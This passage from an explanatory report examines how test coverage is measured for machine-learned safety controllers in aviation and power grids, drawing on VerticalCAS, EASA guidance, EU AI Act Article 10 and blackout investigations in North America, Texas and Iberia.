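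The other rule removes about half of the 192,000 cells by itself. It assumes that the other aircraft is level and excludes encounters in which the two would then be moving apart, such as when the pilot's aircraft is below and descending. This also excludes some encounters in which the aircraft are converging. For example, if the pilot's aircraft is 500 feet below and descending at 1,000 feet per minute while the other descends at 2,000 feet per minute, they will reach the same altitude in 30 seconds.

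Even when the other aircraft is flying level, the rule excludes cases that a tester might want. A faulty network could tell a pilot who is safely descending away from that aircraft to climb towards it. The researchers say they removed no safety-relevant combination, but this is true only if the network's advice never turns a harmless encounter into a dangerous one.

Coverage fell from 3.36% to 2.62% in the second step because the removed cells included 4,454 of the 6,455 occupied ones, or more than two thirds. These cells contained encounters that the researchers considered unnecessary to test. The low score doesn't show that VerticalCAS is unsafe, since the earlier simulations weren't designed to cover the domain. The measurement is useful because it identifies 74,415 untested combinations, which a developer can turn into new scenarios.

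Filling every cell would still leave large gaps inside the cells. Each vertical-speed bin is 200 feet per minute wide, so two encounters that share a cell one minute before closest approach can end with vertical separations that differ by 200 feet, twice the near-collision threshold. One may be a near collision and the other safe, yet a single test counts as covering both.

The number of tests required also depends on how EASA's guidance is read. If LM-16 means that every pair of values must appear together, 6,000 well-chosen tests are enough for the three remaining variables, but they would reach only 3.1% of the 192,000 cells. A near collision depends on the altitude gap, the vertical speed and the time left together, so covering only pairs could miss the dangerous combinations.

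Stefani and colleagues regard a covered cell as exercised, but not as shown to be safe. They cite a model from software testing in which a test exposes a fault only if the test runs the faulty part, the fault corrupts the program's state, and the error reaches the output. Covering a cell meets only the first condition. They suggest deliberately inserting faults to check whether the tests detect them.

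### When the definition leaves something out

A developer can also reach full coverage of a badly defined domain. Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues (2023), in *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*, give the example of a learned system for take-off. Its written domain allows speeds up to Mach 0.4 (40% of the speed of sound) and altitudes from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet above. Heavy cargo aircraft can exceed Mach 0.4 during take-off. If an airline uses the system on them, it will operate at speeds its developers never required it to handle, even if the tests covered the whole written domain.

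In the same example, the developers have too few records of take-offs below sea level, so they restrict the model to altitudes of zero and above. This is sensible if another part of the system takes over below sea level. The restriction also raises the coverage score by removing the empty cells from the calculation, although the aircraft still uses the same airports.

A missing parameter is harder to detect than a range that is too narrow. Kaakai and colleagues use the term "novelty" for data that are within range for every listed parameter but would fall outside the domain if the developers had listed one more. An alarm that checks only the listed ranges will not detect these data.

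### The EU's data rules for electricity

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classes AI systems as high-risk if they serve as safety components in the supply of electricity. Article 10 requires their training, validation and test data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the intended purpose. The data must also reflect the place and setting in which the system will work, so a controller for one country's grid could need different data from one for its neighbour's. Article 10 doesn't require a coverage score or set a minimum score.

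This rule may not cover every learned grid controller. The Act's introductory text describes safety components of infrastructure as systems that directly protect the infrastructure or people but are not necessary for the infrastructure to function. A program that detects dangerous overloads fits that description better than one that sets generator output all day.

The Act originally applied these requirements from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to 2 December 2027 at the latest. Aviation follows a separate route, in which EASA writes the Act's requirements into aviation rules. EASA presents its own November 2025 proposal as a response to the section of the Act that contains Article 10.

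*Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing* (2023) criticised the draft of Article 10, arguing that "sufficiently representative" means nothing for a test set unless the tester draws it at random from a well-defined distribution after training the model. The objection is sound for tests that estimate a failure rate, but not for tests that search for rare emergencies.

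### The North American blackout of 2003

The grid disturbances described here are relevant because developers of learned controllers take their training scenarios from the same kinds of outage lists and simulators that grid operators use. Learned controllers did not cause any of these disturbances.

On 14 August 2003, about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power. The official *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout in the United States and Canada* (U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force, 2004) traced the start of the collapse to Ohio, where three high-voltage lines sagged into trees and disconnected between 15:05 and 15:41.

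The investigators' simulations showed that, just before the first line failed, the grid could withstand any one of more than 800 contingencies, including the loss of that line. The grid would therefore have passed a single-outage (N-1) check about an hour before the blackout. N-1 security lasts only if operators adjust the grid after each loss. The alarm software in the local control room had stopped working, and the operators did not realise they were losing lines.

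The task force criticised the local utility, FirstEnergy, for failing to study multiple outages and extreme conditions properly. A longer outage list might have included these three lines, but a method that treats outages as independent would have greatly underestimated the probability of losing all three together, because the failures had the same cause, poor tree-trimming.

A simulator that disconnects lines only when they are overloaded would also have kept all three lines in service, since each was carrying less than its emergency limit. Grid data sets don't usually include the height of the trees or the state of the alarm software.

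Simulations made after the blackout also showed that the planning models' assumptions about the reactive power of generators and loads were often inaccurate. Training data from such a model could cover every load level and still put the security boundary in the wrong place.

### Solar farms near Odessa, Texas

On 9 May 2021, a fault at a gas-fired power station near Odessa disconnected 192 MW of generation. Solar farms up to 200 miles away then reduced their output by another 1,112 MW. *Odessa Disturbance* (2021) describes the investigation by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the continent's grids, and its regional partner Texas RE.

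The fault was ordinary, and a list of single contingencies would normally include one like it, but the studies had missed how the solar farms would respond. Their inverters, which convert solar power for the grid, should have kept operating. Some lost synchronization with the grid, while others detected a high voltage and shut down.

Planners usually simulate such faults with a model that treats the grid's three phases as balanced and leaves out the inverters' fastest controls. Many of the shutdowns depended on those details, so the usual model could not reproduce them. More detailed electromagnetic simulations can, but only if their settings match the equipment on site. The investigators found widespread quality problems in the models that plant owners had supplied.

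A coverage score computed over fault locations and load levels would have counted the 2021 fault as covered. The simulator would have labelled it as the loss of one power station, and a classifier trained on that label would have predicted less than a fifth of the actual loss.

A larger disturbance followed near Odessa on 4 June 2022. According to NERC and Texas RE's *2022 Odessa Disturbance* (2022), the grid lost 2,555 MW, including 1,711 MW of solar power. This was close to the 2,750 MW sudden loss that the grid's operator plans for. Several causes were the same as in 2021. Investigators had already published these failures, but many of the affected plants had not yet corrected them.

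### The Iberian blackout of 2025

On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power. An expert panel of the European grid operators' association, ENTSO-E, published a factual report that October. Voltage rose in parts of Spain and power stations disconnected. Some of them had been absorbing reactive power, which holds voltage down, so their loss pushed the voltage higher and caused more disconnections.

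No earlier blackout in continental Europe had involved a cascade of plants disconnecting because voltage was too high, so historical records of blackouts there contained no example for a learned controller to train on. Simulation could have supplied one, but only with a model that included voltage changes and these disconnections.

The Spanish government's investigation, published in June 2025, found that several power stations had absorbed less reactive power than the rules required, and that some had disconnected before the voltage reached the level at which the rules allowed it. A simulator that assumed every plant followed the rules would have made the grid look safer than it was.

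The ENTSO-E factual report reconstructs the sequence of events mainly from recordings and leaves the causes to a later report. It is therefore weaker evidence about simulators than the Texas investigations, which examined the plants' models directly.

### Coverage scores and failures in service

No public record appears to compare a learned controller's coverage score with its later failures in service. The aviation certification process that would produce such scores did not exist in early 2026. The investigations of grid disturbances describe missing studies and inaccurate models but do not calculate how much of the operating region the earlier studies had covered.

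The comparison would also be difficult. Suppose developers divide similar controllers into two equal groups, and the group with higher coverage fails half as often. A study would need to observe about 75 failures in total to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Airlines and grid operators could not accept that many serious failures, so researchers would have to count milder events, such as false alarms or human overrides of the controller. Those events are more common but may have different causes from the failures that lead to a crash or a blackout.
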